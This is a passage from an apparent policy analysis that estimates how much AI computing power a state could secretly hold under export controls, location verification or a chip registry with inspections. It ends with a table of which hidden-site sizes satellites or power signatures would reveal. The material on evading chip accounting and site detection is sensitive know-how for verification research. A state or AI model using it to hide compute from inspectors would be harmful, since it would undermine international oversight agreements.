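| Legal imports | about 460,000 | Nvidia and AMD, through their sales |
| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 | Often only the seller to the first buyer |
| Made by Chinese companies | about 904,000 | Nobody has a full count |

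Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000. If the state left a tenth of its legal and Chinese-made chips out of its declarations, its secret stock would grow by about 136,000 H100e. The model does not include such omissions, so its results are too low if the state is willing to make them.

The failure rate is a guess between the repair trade's 20% to 50% a year and the American supercomputing center's 0.45%. If 20% of chips break and repair shops save three in four, 5% are lost. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract burnt-out chips from its totals and considers it unsettled how well engineers outside Nvidia can fix them. The model therefore uses a range of 1% to 15%. According to IFP, earlier generations were used to train leading models for roughly four years, so obsolescence matters less over three years.

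No state has ever had to declare its AI chips, so there is no evidence for what share it would hide, and half is only a round-number assumption. But existing estimates would not expose a false declaration of this size. If China declared 330,000 H100e of smuggled chips and hid another 330,000, the declared amount would fall inside Epoch AI's interval, so inspectors could not use that estimate to show that any chips were missing.

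### Three regimes

**Export controls as enforced in 2023 to 2025.** Nobody had to declare smuggled chips in those years, so the whole starting stock stays unrecorded. Chips keep arriving at the 2025 rate, and the stock shrinks only when chips fail.

Adding **location verification and licences for transit countries** to the same controls reduces the inflow of chips, by 60% in the central assumption. It does not affect the old chips, because they don't have to respond to a landmark server and nobody has to declare them.

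That figure assumes that half the inflow passes through fronts the size of Company-1 and the other half travels in small lots. By the earlier calculation, a 90-day reporting deadline would cut the flow through such fronts by seven-eighths. The assumed cut for small lots is one-third, because a licence requirement would stop the least convincing shell companies but exempt buyers with an American parent. The average of the two cuts is about 60%.

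The licences cover the countries that smugglers are known to have used, including Malaysia, whose server exports show the gap reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But smugglers could replace a blocked front company with another, or move to an unlisted country. The 60% figure is only an assumption. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling location checks would deter. The late-2026 shortage in Shenzhen suggests, though, that a large cut is possible for at least a few weeks.

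**A universal registry with inspections.** The central assumptions are that the inflow falls by 90% and that half of the old chips stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) would probably consider 90% cautious, because in *How to Catch a GPU* they expect tracking from the factory onwards to be technically sufficient. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Their argument depends on how few companies the supply chain relies on, among them the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could watch all of these companies, and in the worst case governments could halt production. A secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex.

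But their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, and it doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A state might also under-report its own factories' output or buy second-hand chips whose owners nobody recorded. The earlier illustrations put these sources at about 25,000 and 20,000 H100e a year, together close to the 48,000 that would remain after a 90% cut. The registry would close much of the second-hand route, so a larger cut is possible if inspectors also have full access to the factories.

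The low and high cases use these assumptions:

| Regime | Low volume | Central | High volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 2023 to 2025 | No cut | No cut | No cut |
| With location checks and transit licences | Inflow cut by 85%, because the late-2026 shortage lasts | Cut by 60%, because checks stop most large fronts | Cut by 25%, because smugglers find new countries and use chips without the feature |
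| Registry with inspections | Inflow cut by 98% and 20% of old chips hidden, because monitors work inside factories and an amnesty brings out old chips | Cut by 90%, half of old chips hidden | Cut by 70% and 80% of old chips hidden, because the state obstructs inspectors and non-members supply it |

The low cases also use the bottom of Epoch AI's two intervals and a 15% failure rate, and the high cases use the top and a 1% failure rate. The next table gives the secret stock after three years and compares it with the world's stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e, and with Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million H100e from July 2026, and in November called it the world's largest AI data center.

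| Regime | Case | Secret stock (H100e) | Share of world stock | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 2023 to 2025 | Low | 664,000 | 3.3% | 0.6 times |
| | Central | 1.94 million | 9.7% | 1.8 times |
| | High | 5.38 million | 27% | 4.9 times |
| With location checks and transit licences | Low | 251,000 | 1.3% | 0.2 times |
| | Central | 1.11 million | 5.6% | 1.0 times |
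| | High | 4.42 million | 22% | 4.0 times |
| Registry with inspections | Low | 45,000 | 0.2% | 0.04 times |
| | Central | 420,000 | 2.1% | 0.4 times |
| | High | 2.39 million | 12% | 2.2 times |

The low and high cases set every input to its extreme at the same time, which is unlikely, so the realistic ranges are narrower. It is fairer to compare the regimes within the same case, because the number of chips already smuggled doesn't depend on which regime comes afterwards. On that basis, the registry reduces the secret stock by 93% in the low case, 78% in the central case and 56% in the high case. The registry's high case is larger than the central case for export controls because the two cases use different inputs, not because a registry might make things worse.

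Old chips dominate the stock only where something has cut the inflow. In the central cases, they make up 29% of the stock under export controls, about half with location checks and two-thirds under the registry.

A country without a grey market would start with almost no old chips. If it smuggled in 10,000 H100e a year, it would have about 28,500 after three years, which is 0.14% of the world's stock and less than 3% of Colossus 2.

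### Why the program wouldn't get all the old chips

Companies, rather than the government, would hold most of the 330,000 hidden H100e in the central case, because dealers in China sell mostly to companies that want the chips to train and run their own models. If the mix of chip types matched Epoch AI's estimate, 330,000 H100e would be about 232,000 chips, many of them bought in small lots.

The Chinese government could order companies to hand over their chips, and it could afford to compensate them. At the price of a smuggled B200 server in July 2025, about $21,000 per H100e, compensation would cost $6.9 billion. Keeping the transfer secret would be harder. A company that lost its chips would have to cut back its services, which customers would notice, and its engineers would know where the machines had gone. If this happened at hundreds of companies, thousands of people would learn about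 the program.

The state could instead borrow the chips without moving them. They would be scattered over many sites, some in clusters that mix several chip models. Even so, Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. But the companies would know that someone else was using their machines.

Some owners might even hide their chips from the Chinese government. A company that expected American prosecution, or feared that officials would take its chips, would have reason not to declare them to anyone.

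Suppose the program obtained a tenth of the hidden old chips and half of the new ones. The share of new chips is higher because the state would probably be the main buyer once undeclared purchases broke an agreement. After three years the program would have about 97,000 H100e, of which 28,000 would be old chips and 68,000 new. That is 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or 9% of Colossus 2. If the government took half of the old chips, the program would have 210,000 H100e. Most of the chips hidden in the country would be old, but the program could get more from new purchases unless the state was willing to take chips from its own companies.

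### What changes the result most

The table changes one input at a time in the central registry case. The results are again for the whole country, after failures.

| Change | Secret stock after three years (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 420,000 |
| Owners hide 20% or 80% of old chips | 250,000 or 590,000 |
| Investigators had found 50% or 10% of smuggled chips | 168,000 or 840,000 |
| The agreement starts one or two years later | 626,000 or 831,000 |
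| Inflow grows 2.5 times a year with world output | 1.43 million |
| 15% or 1% of chips fail each year | 326,000 or 463,000 |

#### Detection rate

In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg and said it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. In this model, the estimate at 90% is five times the estimate at 50%. Those two rows divide the discounted known cases, about 132,000 H100e, by the detection rate. At the median detection rate of 25%, the method gives 336,000, which is less than the central case because it leaves out the evidence from dealers that raised Epoch AI's median to 660,000.

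The detection rate affects both the starting stock and the inflow, since they come from the same estimate. Better enforcement after the agreement began would therefore not correct a mistake in that estimate. If investigators had found only one smuggled chip in ten before the agreement, most of the extra chips would already be in China.

#### Stockpiling

Negotiations would alert every participant that unrecorded chips were about to become harder to buy. Even if none of them bought more in response, each year of delay at the 2025 rate would add 480,000 H100e, and half of these, 240,000, would stay hidden. That is more than would be added to the hidden stock over the next three years under the registry. Because 2026 is over or nearly over, the starting stock for any real agreement is probably larger than the 660,000 in the model, but nobody has published an estimate of how much larger.

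A state could also deliberately stockpile chips and hide everything it bought. At the July 2025 price, 100,000 H100e would have cost about $2.1 billion. In late 2026, dealers were asking $3 million for a B300 server. At that price, the same computing power would cost about $15 billion, or 6% of China's announced defence budget, if a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100e. However, the dealers had few servers to sell.

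Governments could limit stockpiling by starting to record chips' serial numbers at the factory before negotiations begin. If manufacturers kept full records from 2027 and an agreement began in 2029, inspectors would know how many of the chips sold in those two years were missing, but not where they were. The records would not cover chips sold before 2027.

#### Growth in world output

The central case keeps the inflow flat, which would make sense if an agreement also froze chip production. Without a freeze, output could grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If smugglers had kept the same share of a market growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have brought in 1.2 million H100e in the first year, 3 million in the second and 7.5 million in the third. A 90% cut would still let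 1.17 million through over the three years. The old chips would then be only a fifth of the secret stock.

Smuggling would probably not grow that fast, given the shortage of late 2026. But the calculation shows that a fixed percentage cut lets more chips through every year if production keeps growing.

A growing world stock would make any secret stock relatively smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, which means about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. The table shows what the secret stock's share would be after three years at different growth rates.

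| World output after 2025 | World stock after three years | Secret stock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 20 million | 420,000 | 2.1% |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 60 million | 420,000 | 0.7% |
| Grows 2.5 times a year, and inflow with it | 345 million | 1.43 million | 0.4% |

The first row combines a flat inflow with a halt to production, so any further chips the state obtained would have to come from the existing stock.

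The central registry result would also be smaller relative to a single large cluster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest planned site would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. The result would be 11% of that site, compared with 38% of Colossus 2. Old chips would become outdated even faster for running models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power alone, because newer chips also have better memory and links.

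### Published estimates of hidden computing power

The closest published figure to the model's result is from Koopmanschap and Barten, who estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for worldwide. They started with Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million and subtracted the 15.7 million that it had traced to particular large companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to others, some known and some unknown. They judge that researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million.

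Unlike the model's 420,000, this figure covers the whole world and includes any chip whose owner the public can't identify, even if the owner isn't hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten use it as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster, not as an estimate of how much any state has hidden. They write of "chips", but the 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's total in H100e, so the one million is almost certainly in H100e too. In the last step, they reduce 4.5 million to one million by judgement, without a calculation.

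The unaccounted million and the smuggling estimate also overlap, so adding them would count many chips twice. Epoch AI's count for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips, so those chips are probably among the 3.36 million that belong to others. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were also among the unaccounted million, they would make up two-thirds of it.

Other researchers have studied how large a hidden site could be, but they don't estimate how many chips a state could hide in total. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that inspectors could find the large ones within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody tries to conceal them, but they can't rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would stay hidden. The table applies these descriptions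 to the model's 420,000 H100e.

| Size of each site | Sites needed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 4 | A continuous load of about 100 megawatts and very large cooling equipment |
| 10,000 H100e | 42 | About 10 megawatts, and cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 H100e | 420 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
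| 100 H100e | 4,200 | Almost nothing, since the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

Forty-two sites of 10 megawatts would be a noticeable addition to the world's data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers are above that size, although it probably misses many private and Chinese ones. Smaller sites would be much harder to identify, but building and connecting 420 of them would take far more people, any of whom might reveal the project.

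The 10,000 threshold comes from a single test with public satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government could do more to hide a site than the owners in the test, who had no reason to disguise their cooling equipment.
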